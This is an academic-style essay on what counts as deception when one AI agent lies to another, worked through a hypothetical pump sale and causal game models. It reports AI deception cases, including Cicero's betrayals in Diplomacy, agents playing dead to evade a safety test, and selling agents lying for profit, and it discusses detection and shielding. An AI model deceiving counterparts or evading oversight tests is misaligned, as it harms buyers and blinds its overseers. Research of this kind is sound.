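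This sense is also very broad. The script that buys a pump whenever a field reads "sound" can be wrong in this way, although it fails Thormann's test for generalized belief. A coin slot that accepts a slug can be wrong in this way too. Since someone makes or chooses a slug to fool the machine, using one would also count as deception.

Biologists may be using "deception" in a technical sense, and some say "functional deception" to mark the difference. Artiga and Paternotte reply that biologists rely on intuitions about human deception when they decide which animals deceive, and that it is often hard to tell whether a monkey acts intentionally. They therefore prefer a single account for people and animals. *Deception as Mimicry*, which defends the functional theory against later objections, adds that game theory has tended to lead to the wrong kind of definition, partly because of its focus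 on deceptive signals. Some deceivers, such as passion flowers with growths that look like butterfly eggs, may send no signal.

These arguments show that the first premise is false in one established sense of "deception", but not that it is false in the ordinary sense, which is what people mean when they accuse a seller of deceiving them.

### Definitions written for AI systems

AI researchers face a problem similar to that of biologists, but they have mostly focused on AI as the deceiver. They want to be able to say that a chatbot deceived someone without proving that it intended to.

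In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically gives others false beliefs because this serves some end other than the truth. One of their cases is Cicero, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. The definition requires the other players to have false beliefs, but Cicero itself need not have beliefs or goals.

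The players Cicero betrayed were people, so the requirement of a false belief was easy to satisfy. But Park and colleagues also include a case in which AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test meant to eliminate the fastest-replicating ones. If misleading that test was deception, a wrong test result is enough for a "false belief", and a buying agent that records a defective pump as sound would certainly have one.

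Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, sets a minimum requirement for being able to deceive. As Thormann quotes it, a system must be able to cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, through behaviour that occurs because the false or missing beliefs further its goals. A system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The definition applies this undemanding test only to the deceiver's goals. If one also applied it to the target's beliefs, the buying agent would have beliefs.

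Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive about some question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, she has seen all the information on the question that is available to humanity as a whole, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it.

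Read strictly, this definition would count truthful private information as deceptive, which is a problem for trade because sellers often know things that the public does not. If the pump's inspection record is public, a buyer who had read it would put the probability that the pump is sound near 0, so a report that raises the buyer's estimate from 0.4 to 0.57 is deceptive. If the record is private, public information would leave the buyer at 0.4, and the false report is still deceptive because it moves the buyer away from that figure. But an honest report about a sound pump would also move the buyer away from 0.4, so it would count as deceptive for the same reason.

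Tarsney wrote the definition for human listeners and estimated that testing even one AI system against it would take thousands of hours of human work. The definition would be much easier to test with an AI listener, because a researcher could run a second copy of the buying agent, give it the inspection record and plenty of time, and compare its answer with the first copy's. "Belief" would then mean the probability that the agent states or acts on.

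*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) treats belief as a probability in a model of the listener's choices. It measures deception by how much worse off the listener is than if the speaker had said nothing. Without the report, the buying agent would have refused the pump and the firm would have lost nothing, so by this measure the report's deception is $3,000. The measure can also include how much less accurate the listener's beliefs become.

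In one study, 50 people rated how deceptive a speaker was in various conversations, including some between a house seller and a buyer. In the house sales, the ratings correlated at 0.34 with the listener's loss and at 0.67 with the damage to the listener's beliefs. Combining the two measures raised the correlation only to 0.70. This suggests that people judge deception more by its effect on the listener's beliefs than by the listener's loss. But the listener was always presented as a person, so the raters had no reason to doubt that the listener had beliefs.

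Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey with the same short title as the one by Park's group, expressly include AI systems as targets. They describe one language model sending another a prompt that leads it to a wrong conclusion and an action that favours the sender. Under their formal definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, whether short-term or long-term, direct or indirect.
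2. The action is a rational response given the receiver's belief, under some model of decision-making or bounded rationality.
3. The receiver's belief is objectively misaligned with the sender's belief, though it may not be false.

The pump sale meets all three conditions. The seller makes $7,000, paying is rational for a buyer that puts the probability of a sound pump at 0.57, and the selling agent knows the pump is defective. Chen and colleagues say their definition avoids attributing intentions to AI systems, but it still attributes beliefs to both sides. A sceptic who thinks neither agent has beliefs would say the third condition is never met. Chen and colleagues also allow the receiver to be the reward function that scores an AI system during training, which suggests they mean something much weaker than ordinary belief.

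*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, defines deception as a material misrepresentation that conflicts with a set of reference facts or goes beyond what they support. The definition leaves out the receiver's beliefs because the auditors have only those facts and a transcript. The false report about the pump would count as deception even if the buying agent had ignored it.

| Definition | Is the pump report deceptive? | What "belief" must mean if the target is an AI agent |
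|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Yes, if sellers send such reports systematically | No belief needed, only a change in probabilities |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Yes, if its function is to misinform | No belief needed, only a state that can be wrong |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, if it is part of a regular pattern | A false belief, or at least a wrong result like that of the safety test |
| Dung | It shows a capacity for deception, if the seller's goals explain it | A state that helps to explain the payment |
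| Tarsney | Yes, but some honest reports may be too | The probability that the agent states or acts on |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Yes, because the firm would have done better without it | A probability in a model of the agent's choice |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | A state that makes paying rational and can be compared with the seller's |
| *ASSERT* | Yes, because it conflicts with the inspection record | No belief needed |

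Most definitions written for AI drop the deceiver's intention but keep the target's belief. To use them to judge whether a selling agent deceived a buying agent, we must first decide what counts as a belief in the buying agent. *ASSERT* avoids this step, but does so by assessing what the seller said instead of what happened to the buyer.

### Honest errors, broken sensors and lucky truths

Thormann argues that definitions based on behaviour confuse deception with error. In one of his examples, it is Monday, but Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. She tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar, and he laughs at her for not knowing what day it is. She hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her.

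Mary has made a mistake, but her behaviour fits both Tarsney's definition and Dung's. She moved John away from what he would believe if he knew the date, and she did it because his believing her would stop the mockery. A selling agent would be in the same position if an inspector mixed up two records and the agent used the wrong one to persuade a doubtful buyer. Thormann acknowledges that neither definition was meant to cover deception in full. Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, and Dung was defining a minimal capacity. Dung agrees that when a system has beliefs, those beliefs matter more than whether an error serves its goals.

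The definition by Chen and colleagues handles this case correctly, because the seller and the buyer share a mistaken belief. Their account has more trouble with errors that benefit the system making them. They say that a made-up claim is deceptive if it has three observable features: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does to the system's advantage. Suppose a developer trains a selling agent to maximise sales, and the agent comes to classify doubtful pumps as sound. Its reports could have all three features and still match its own classification, which would make them deceptive by this test but not by the formal definition.

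The functional account works better here. If training preserved the agent's falsely optimistic reports because they sold pumps, misinforming buyers is plausibly the function of those reports, even if the developer never wanted that. But applying this account requires knowing why training produced the behaviour, and a buyer will rarely know.

Suppose a pressure sensor on the pump is stuck at "normal" and the selling agent passes on the reading in good faith. On the functional account, this is a malfunction, because the sensor's function is to measure pressure. If the seller discovers the fault and keeps the sensor because it helps to sell pumps, the false reading acquires the function of misinforming buyers, and the seller is now deceiving them. *ASSERT* would count the agent's statement as a misrepresentation in both cases, as long as the auditors knew the true pressure. This helps find false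 statements but does not distinguish the honest seller from the dishonest one.

In the last case, the receiver's belief is true but the sender thinks it is false. Suppose the selling agent has the wrong inspection record and thinks the pump is defective, but reports it as sound to make the sale. The pump is in fact sound. The firm pays $7,000 for something worth $10,000 to it and gains $3,000. Under the standard definition this is only attempted deception, because the buyer has no false belief, and Thormann would also call it that. But it meets all three conditions set by Chen and colleagues, who explicitly allow the receiver's belief to be true. Their definition may be useful for catching dishonest sellers, but it wrongly counts the buyer as deceived, even though the buyer has learned the truth and made a good purchase.

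### Whether the harm is enough

Defenders of behavioural definitions can reply that these difficulties matter little in practice. Tarsney points out that if an AI system can persuade people to buy a harmful product, "it poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". The same point applies to the target, since the firm loses $3,000 whether its buying agent believed the report, had some state resembling a belief, or only followed a rule.

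Thormann accepts the point about danger but thinks that a system's inner states help predict how dangerous it is. A system that tracks what its target knows can adapt its story accordingly, unlike one that only repeats a trick. The receiver's inner states also matter. A buying agent that weighs evidence can learn to discount a dishonest seller's reports, whereas the script will keep paying until someone rewrites it.

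Harm is a good reason to protect buying agents from false reports, but a weak reason to call those reports deception. A thief who took $3,000 from the firm's account would cause the same loss without deceiving anyone. So would a seller who hid a command to pay in the listing, if the agent simply obeyed it. The false report differs in that it works by giving the buying agent apparent evidence about the pump, and the agent pays because a sound pump would be worth the price. A definition could require this without requiring a mind, but it would need a test for whether the agent was responding to the report as evidence. One attempt at such a test, used in definitions of deception in causal games, is to examine how the agent's decision would change if the facts or the report were different.

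## The causal definition, worked through a sale

One way to find out what a buying agent believes is to ask what it would have done if it had seen for itself whether the pump was sound. Ward and colleagues built a causal definition of deception around that question. They keep the standard definition's belief condition, but software can meet it without anyone first settling whether the software has a mind. Applying their definition requires modeling the sale as a structural causal game.

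### The parts of a causal game

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, developed these models by combining Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect with game theory, the mathematics of how decision-makers respond to one another. A causal game is a diagram with numbers behind it. It contains three kinds of variable:

- chance variables, which are facts that no player chooses, such as the condition of the pump
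- decision variables, which are the players' choices, such as what to report and whether to pay
- payoff variables, which are what each player gains or loses.

A solid arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. A dotted arrow into a decision means the player can see that variable when deciding. The arrows cannot form a loop.

Each player follows a policy, a rule that fixes its choice for everything it might see. Players pick the policies with the highest expected payoffs. If no player could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The facts set by chance and the players' policies together determine every other variable. One can then change a single variable or arrow and work out what would have happened.

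The pump sale needs six variables. This time one in five sellers of defective pumps lies, instead of half, and the game includes a reason why only some of them lie.

| Variable | What sets it | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the pump | Chance | Sound (40%) or defective (60%) |
| Seller's reputation | Chance | Worth protecting (80%) or not (20%) |
| Report | The selling agent, which sees both chance variables | "Sound" or "defective" |
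| Payment | The buying agent, which sees only the report | Pay $7,000 or decline |
| Seller's payoff | The payment, less a cost if the report is false | $7,000 or nothing, less $10,000 for a false report by a seller with a reputation to protect, or $100 for one without |
| Firm's payoff | The payment and the condition of the pump | A gain of $3,000, a loss of $3,000, or nothing |

A seller with a reputation to protect would end up $3,000 worse off by lying about a defective pump, so it tells the truth. A seller without one clears $6,900 by lying, so it lies. Out of 100 pumps, the 40 sound ones and 12 of the defective ones therefore come with a report of "sound". The chance that such a report is true is

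40 / (40 + 12) ≈ 0.77,

and a pump with that report is worth on average

(40 × $10,000 + 12 × $4,000) / 52 ≈ $8,600.

Without a report, the average value was $6,400, and the buying agent declined to pay $7,000. After a report of "sound", it expects to gain about $1,600, so it buys. It declines after a report of "defective", which is always true in this market. Neither side can do better by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

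### Testing the false report against the definition

Ward and colleagues define an agent as believing a proposition if it acts as though it knows the proposition is true and "would have acted differently" had it known the proposition was false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) takes the same definitions from a longer paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, but uses "observed" where the first version has "know". This is an improvement because most accounts of knowledge already include belief. "Observed" also has a plain meaning in the model, where one adds a dotted arrow from the pump's condition to the payment and works out what the buying agent would do.

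The agent would pay and gain $3,000 if it saw that the pump was sound, and would decline if it saw a defect. When it reads a report of "sound", it pays, as it would if it had seen that the pump was sound. It therefore believes that the pump is sound, and this belief is false if the pump is defective.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance, which means acting as though one were certain. Ward and colleagues deliberately treat the two as the same, arguing that acceptance is what matters when agents have reasons to influence each other's behaviour. This answers the earlier worry that a buyer who puts the chance of a sound pump at only 57% hardly believes outright that it is sound. The buyer accepts that the pump is sound, because it pays the full price at 57%, as it would at 100%.

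The definition of intention has the same form. An agent intends an effect if that effect was the reason for its decision, so that it would have decided otherwise had the effect already been guaranteed. Suppose the buying agent were certain to pay no matter what the report said. A seller with no reputation to protect would then get $7,000 for an honest report and $6,900 for a false one, so it would be honest. This means that in the actual sale, the seller lied to get the payment.

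*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) loosens this definition slightly, so that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good. The change matters when lying carries no penalty. A seller guaranteed payment would then have no reason to prefer either report and might keep lying. If it did, the payment would count as intended only under the newer wording.

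The test also separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it. The seller likewise does not intend the firm's $3,000 loss, because a guarantee of that loss gives the seller no reason to be honest.

With belief and intention in place, a sender deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

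1. The sender intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

The lying seller meets the first condition because it wrote the report to get the payment, and the buying agent meets the second. The third depends on applying the belief test to the selling agent. Its report does not respond to the pump's actual state, since it reports "sound" whether the pump is sound or defective, so it does not count as believing that the pump is sound. All three conditions hold in one of the four possible cases.

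| Pump | Reputation to protect? | Share of cases | Report | Buying agent | Firm's payoff | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | 32% | "Sound" | Pays | +$3,000 | No |
| Sound | No | 8% | "Sound" | Pays | +$3,000 | No |
| Defective | Yes | 48% | "Defective" | Declines | $0 | No |
| Defective | No | 12% | "Sound" | Pays | −$3,000 | Yes |

In the last case, the lie caused the $3,000 loss, because the agent would have declined if the report had been honest. The agent was still right to rely on reports. Over 100 pumps, it gains $120,000 on the sound ones and loses $36,000 on the 12 it was lied to about, which leaves the firm $84,000 ahead.

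The definition also handles well several cases that caused trouble for definitions based only on a signal's effects. If a seller with a reputation to protect reads the wrong inspection record, it believes its own report, because it would have reported the defect if it had observed it. The third condition therefore fails. If a software fault changes an honest "defective" to "sound", the seller did not write the report to get the payment. If the seller lies that a pump is sound and the pump turns out to be sound, the second condition fails.

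Under the causal definition, a seller that never inspects its pumps and calls them all sound deceives the buyers of defective ones, which agrees with Carson's version of the standard definition. But the same reasoning gives an awkward result when a dishonest seller is itself mistaken. Suppose the wrong record convinces it that a defective pump is sound. It reports "sound", as it would have anyway. Its report does not depend on the pump's condition, so the causal definition counts this as deception. Most people would say that the seller was prepared to lie but happened to say what it thought was true.

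### Beliefs that the test invents or misses

The main example from Ward and colleagues is a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It chooses to defend or retreat, and the target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it cares twice as much about not being attacked. In the equilibrium Ward and colleagues analyse, weak and strong signallers both defend, and the target never attacks.

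A weak signaller deceives the target under their definition. Yet the target learns nothing false from the defence, because every signaller defends and the probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. The defence would not be misinformation under Skyrms's test, which requires a change in the probabilities.

Suppose a pump is priced at $6,000 and every seller reports that its pump is sound. The reports carry no information, but a pump is worth $6,400 on average, so the agent buys it. It would also buy if it saw that the pump was sound, and it would decline if it saw a defect. Under the causal definition, the agent therefore believes that the pump is sound, even though it puts the chance of that at only 40%. A person who bought on those terms would say they were taking a gamble. There is a case for calling this deception, since the agent would have declined if the seller had admitted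 the defect. But the agent only accepts that the pump is sound, in the philosophers' sense of acting as if it were true, and a sceptic about machine belief can grant that without abandoning their scepticism.

The test also misses some beliefs. At $3,500, even a defective pump is a bargain, so the buying agent would buy the pump regardless of what it saw. Because its decision does not depend on the pump's condition, the test treats the agent as having no belief about that condition, even if it has read many favorable reports.

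The result can also change with the form of the decision. Suppose the buying agent states the most it would pay instead of accepting or declining. After a report of "sound", its limit is about $8,600, compared with $10,000 if it had observed a sound pump and $4,000 if it had observed a defective one. The agent is not acting as though it had observed either, so under the definition it holds neither belief and has not been deceived. But the false report has raised its limit by about $2,200, and the firm could lose more than it did at the fixed price. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would. This is a serious gap for bargaining agents, and the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder estimated from models' answers would be a better measure.

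Another limitation they mention is that an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it believes. The $7,000 sale shows how easily this happens. Suppose the buying agent has a report of "sound" and can also see the seller's reputation. Sellers with a reputation to protect are always honest, so the agent would buy from them. Of every 100 sellers, 20 have no such reputation. Of those 20, 8 have sound pumps and 12 have defective ones, but all report "sound". Their pumps are worth $6,400 on average, so the agent would decline. By the definition, an agent that pays therefore believes the seller has a reputation to protect, even if nobody has mentioned reputation.

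The single payment is consistent with the agent having a belief about the pump, the seller, or both. An observer could partly tell these apart from the agent's other decisions, such as whether it would pay for an inspection or order from the same seller again.

### Formal results and early experiments

The best-known formal results are based on an earlier definition that does not mention belief or intention. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines when a player has an incentive to deceive. Roughly, a player has one if its best policy influences the target's decision, if it would lose that influence when the target could observe the fact in question, and if the target decides differently without observing that fact than it would after observing it.

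They proved that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable that the target observes whenever it decides. A similar result holds for the 2023 definition. Suppose the buying agent sees that the pump is defective. Whatever it then does is what it does on observing a defect. To believe that the pump was sound, it would have to do something else, which is impossible.

The theorem protects an agent only when it observes the variable itself. An agent that reads a test certificate, or even a pressure gauge wired to the pump, observes the certificate or the gauge, not the pump's condition. Nearly everything a buying agent receives is a message about the goods, so the theorem protects it much less than it may seem to.

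Another result is that honesty is best for the target, provided that the sender affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. In the pump market, the firm would make $120,000 per 100 pumps if every seller were honest, compared with $84,000 if one in five lied about defects. The condition would fail if a false written report entitled the firm to a refund, because the report would then affect the firm's payoff directly. In that case, the firm might lose nothing from a lie.

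The 2022 definition was very broad. In one example, an AI system that guards a diamond is rewarded for accurate predictions, so it gives the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand. The definition counts this as an incentive to deceive, although the system gains nothing from the operator's confusion. The intention requirement added in 2023 excludes this case because the system would get its reward whatever the operator concluded. More generally, Ward and colleagues proved in 2024 that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its own payoff. An inspection agent that earns a flat fee whether or not the sale goes through cannot intend the buying agent's payment, so under this definition it cannot deceive the buying agent into paying.

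Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that detects deception. For every combination of chance events, the program works out whether the sender intends the target's decision, what each player believes, and whether the proposition is true. It flags a policy if all the conditions for deception hold for at least one combination of events.

They then compared two ways to train an honest sender. The first removes the arrow from the sender's decision to the target's during training, so that the sender never learns to influence the target. The second, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a higher-reward policy only if the detector does not flag the replacement.

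In the game between the signaller and the target, a sender trained without either method learned to deceive. Both methods produced the best honest policy. In a second game, the target had to bet on which of three numbers had been picked at random. The sender knew the number and usually gained from a correct bet, but one time in ten it could gain more from a wrong one. Its payoff depended entirely on the bet, so cutting the arrow left it with nothing to learn. With shielding, it learned to report the number honestly.

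A selling agent is in much the same position because it earns money only by influencing buyers. Shielding therefore suits trade better. Shielding every seller in the pump market would stop the 12 lies in each 100 pumps and cost the sellers the $82,800 those lies would earn. Without shielding, training would push the agents towards those lies.

These were toy games with a single round of moves and a target whose policy never changed. The detector had to check every combination of chance events, which is impossible in a realistic negotiation. It also needed the truth about the disputed fact, which a buyer doesn't have.

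Later work has tried to help the target protect itself. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, studied agents that reason about each other to different depths. A shallow reasoner cannot correctly infer a deeper one's intentions, but it can notice when the other agent does not behave as its model predicts. It can then switch to a defensive policy, even if that reduces its immediate reward. The study tested this defence in a repeated game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing, and in a game in which one player's gain was the other's loss. The defence made outcomes more equal, and the deeper reasoners exploited the shallow ones less.

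A buying agent could use the same idea. If sellers behave as it expects, 52 in 100 reports should be "sound". If 80 are "sound" instead, it can stop buying without knowing which sellers are lying. Alon and colleagues also did not need to infer the target's beliefs from its behaviour, because they built the target to calculate explicit probabilities.

### A fixed script and a language model

The causal definition applies to the buying agent only if its payment is a decision. If the payment is a chance variable, the buyer is a mechanism with no policy or payoff of its own, and the definition cannot count it as deceived. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent, rather than a mechanism, if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. Sahbane and colleagues adopt this notion of an agent because their definitions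 of belief and intention also depend on how behaviour would adapt.

A rock that happens to fit a pipe is perfectly suited to blocking it, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. In the main example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

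0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

so it should head right. If someone moves the cheese to the left most of the time and the mouse learns this, it should start heading left. There is also a second check, which is to make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If it chooses its direction in order to get the cheese, it should then stop responding to where the cheese is.

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. It passed Thormann's test for generalized beliefs. If Thormann's definition used "agent" in Kenton and colleagues' sense, putting a warm hand on the sensor would no longer count as deceiving the thermostat.

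The fixed buying script pays for any pump listed as "sound". Suppose the firm decides to strip pumps for parts, so that a defective one is worth $8,000 to it, as much as a sound one. A buyer that adapted would start paying for both, but the script would still reject pumps marked "defective". The script is therefore a mechanism, and the seller's false entry misleads it without deceiving it.

But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, the programmer would have written a different script for a firm that wanted parts, so the script and its programmer together pass the test, and a seller could deceive the pair.

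A language model is harder to classify. Its weights stay fixed during the sale, and Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by trial and error and then frozen is generally not an agent, although the training process is. But a capable language model can adapt to what it reads. If the firm tells the model that it now wants pumps for parts, the model will probably buy defective ones too.

Whether this counts as adapting depends on how one treats the instructions. If they are one more input to the model's decision, its policy is the entire rule that maps any text to an action, and that rule is as fixed as the script. If they are how the model learns the rules of the game before it settles on a policy for the sale, its policy does change. The second reading is more reasonable, because under the first, people wouldn't count as adapting either. A human buyer also learns of a change in the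 firm's plans by reading or hearing about it, and the laws governing their brain don't change. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if suitably informed, and mention language as an easy way to inform them.

In 2024, Ward and colleagues argued on similar grounds that one could treat GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an agent. They asked it whether someone who thought they were having a heart attack should chew some aspirin. The answer was to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, the answer was to chew the aspirin. This change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the person to seek help.

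Another of their examples shows how such a test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it changed its behaviour when that outcome was guaranteed. It may instead have failed to recognise the explosive until the user named it, or the name may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

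The same problem would affect a test of what a buying agent believes. A researcher who adds "the pump is defective" to the agent's instructions wants to change only the agent's belief about the pump. But the agent may also conclude that the seller is a fraud and decline to buy for that reason.

Ward and colleagues proved that their behavioural test correctly identifies intention if a system always adapts optimally and changes course only when it gains from the change. No language model is that reliable, so the test is approximate for real buying agents. But a model that changes what it buys when the firm's needs change is much more like the mouse than the thermostat, so it is reasonable to treat it as an agent. If it pays for the defective pump because of the false report, the selling agent has deceived it in the causal sense.

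### The choice of variables

Even this verdict depends on the diagram. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a variable counts as a decision, a payoff or chance depends on which other variables the modeller includes. If a real decision is missing, their method will label the variables it directly affects as decisions instead. For example, if a modeller leaves out the programmer's choice of what script to write, the script's payments will seem to adapt to the firm's needs, because the programmer rewrites the script whenever those needs change. The method will then classify each payment as a decision, and the script will count as something a seller can deceive. If the modeller includes the programmer's choice, the script will count as a mechanism again.

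The number of agents can also change with the diagram's level of detail. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another advises it on how much reward to expect from each. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent, and both are accurate. A buying agent might similarly consist of one model that negotiates and another that approves payments. Whether the seller has deceived one agent or two would depend on how detailed the diagram is.

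Two careful modellers could agree on everything that happened in the sale and still disagree about whom the seller deceived, because they chose different variables. That doesn't make the definition arbitrary. Once the variables are fixed, experiments can show which ones directly affect which others and which ones are decisions. The choice of variables can also be criticised for leaving out something that matters.

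Hammond and colleagues give an example similar to the pump sale. A worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The firm uses an automated hiring system that sees the worker's education but not their temperament. The firm gains by hiring a hard worker and loses by hiring a lazy one. The text describes the hiring decision as the system's, while the diagram assigns both the decision and the payoff to the firm. This difference doesn't matter for predicting who goes to university. But if a lazy worker gets a degree to pass for a hard-working one, the diagram doesn't show whether the worker has deceived the software or the firm. The model of the pump sale has the same ambiguity, because it treats the agent that decides to buy and the firm whose money is spent as a single player.

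## Whether the person behind the agent is the one deceived

When a seller lies to a purchasing clerk, people readily say that the seller has deceived the clerk's employer, even if the employer never hears the lie. If the buying agent is to the firm what the clerk is to the employer, then the selling agent has deceived the firm, and it no longer matters whether software has beliefs. To keep things simple, suppose that a single manager runs the firm. The argument then needs three premises:

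1. The buying agent stands in for the manager.
2. The manager comes to believe something false.
3. The false report caused that belief.

The example of the clerk is of limited help here because the clerk himself believes the false report when he pays, so someone on the employer's side is deceived. Someone who thinks that AI agents have no beliefs cannot say the same of the buying agent. On their view, giving the agent a false report is like putting a lie in a letterbox, which deceives nobody until somebody opens the letter. If the agent does believe the report, the selling agent has deceived it directly. The reply is therefore needed only if the agent believes nothing, and in that case it works only if the manager believes the report.

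A person can be deceived by a statement addressed to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a caller who knows the FBI is listening can deceive the FBI by what the caller says to the person on the line. A selling agent could deceive the manager in the same way, with a message written for software.

### Report, receipt and resale

In the first version of the pump sale, the buying agent forwards the condition report and the manager reads it before approving the order. The manager forms a false belief before the payment, and that belief leads to it. This is ordinary deception in which a program relays the message. Fraud law has long covered lies passed on by someone else. Goldberg, Sebok and Zipursky (2006), in *The Place of Reliance in Fraud*, describe an owner who lies about the value of a company to one investor, who repeats the lie to another. If the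 second investor relies on it and loses money, they may be able to recover the loss from the owner.

If the manager reads the report only after the agent has paid, the manager's false belief cannot explain the payment. The belief may still cause harm, for example if the manager installs the pump without testing it.

In the second version, the manager sees only a receipt for one pump at $7,000. The receipt does not mention the pump's condition, but the manager asked for a sound pump and assumes this is one. That belief is false, and the report is one of its causes. If the report had been honest, the agent would have declined the pump and there would have been no receipt.

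The selling agent probably did not intend the manager to believe this, though. Ward and colleagues test for intention by considering what an agent would have done if the belief had been guaranteed anyway. The selling agent would still have sent the false report, because it earns money only when the buying agent pays. The manager's belief is then a side effect, as the loss of Alice's car was for Bob. A seller that wanted to keep the manager from asking for a refund would intend the belief, because it would need the manager to keep thinking the pump was sound.

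In the third version, the buying agent resells the pump to a second firm's agent for $7,400, and that agent resells it to a third firm's agent for $7,800. Each agent copies the original report into its own listing. The managers see only monthly totals. The first two firms make $400 each, and the third loses $3,800, because the pump is worth only $4,000 to it. No person has any belief about this pump until somebody opens the crate, and the first belief anyone forms may be the correct one, that the pump is defective.

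| What the manager sees | False belief about this pump | When it begins | Does it lead to the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report, before approving the order | It is sound | On reading the report | Yes |
| The report, after the agent has paid | It is sound | On reading the report | No |
| Only a receipt | The firm has bought a sound pump | On reading the receipt | No |
| Nothing, because agents resell the pump | None, unless the last owner assumes that it is sound | On delivery, if at all | No |

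### "My agent buys sound goods"

A defender of the reply could point to a more general belief, the manager's trust in the buying agent. The manager presumably has this trust in all three versions, including the one in which nobody looks at anything, since the manager lets the agent spend money.

However, the manager's trust in the agent may not be mistaken. In the market where one in five sellers of defective pumps lied, 40 of every 52 pumps the agent bought were sound, so a manager who believed the agent usually bought sound pumps was right.

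Suppose instead that the manager believes the agent never buys a defective pump, and that until now it never has. When the false report leads the agent to buy one, the manager's true belief becomes false. But if a thief takes a car from a garage at night, the sleeping owner's belief that the car is there also becomes false, and nobody would call the theft deception for that reason. The thief moved the car without changing what the owner believed. Similarly, the selling agent has changed what the firm owns without changing what the manager believes.

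Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 analysis the Stanford entry discusses, agree with Carson that causing someone to keep a false belief counts as deception. They have in mind cases where the person would otherwise have given up the belief. The manager's trust doesn't meet this condition, because if the selling agent had reported the defect, the buying agent would have declined and the manager would have kept trusting the buying agent. The lie would have sustained that trust only if something had put it in doubt, for example if the manager was thinking of switching the agent off, looked through its recent purchases and found only good reports.

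In November 2025 the Privy Council held that a claimant suing for deceit need not have been consciously aware of the defendant's representation. The case was an appeal from Bermuda in a dispute between Credit Suisse Life and Bidzina Ivanishvili. Mondaq's *Privy Council holds that there is no legal requirement in the tort* explains that an unconscious assumption can be enough, but the defendant's words or acts must have caused it. Mishcon de Reya's *Ignorance is bliss* adds that the claimant must still prove that the representation induced the contract, and that the ruling is persuasive in England but does not bind the courts there.

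This makes the standard for belief much easier to meet, but the manager still does not meet it. The manager's general trust in the agent existed before the seller did anything, so the seller did not cause it. The seller did contribute to the assumption the manager made on seeing the receipt, but the contract already existed by then.

### Whether staying ignorant is enough

Chisholm and Feehan's own definition is much wider. They hold that one can deceive by omission as well as by action, and that leaving someone without a true belief can be deception even if they form no false one. Letting someone remain unaware of an earthquake abroad would count as deception. So would letting the manager remain unaware that the pump is defective. On this view, the seller has deceived all three managers in the resale chain, though none of them has thought about the pump.

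Mahon objects that being ignorant is different from being mistaken. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is does not mistakenly believe that it is Riga. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* treats deceiving people as one way of making them ignorant, which leaves room for ways that involve no deception. Anyone who defends the reply that the manager is deceived must also accept Mahon's position. Its defenders bring in the manager as someone who has the false belief that deception requires. If ignorance were enough, deception would not require a false belief, and there would be no reason to bring in the manager.

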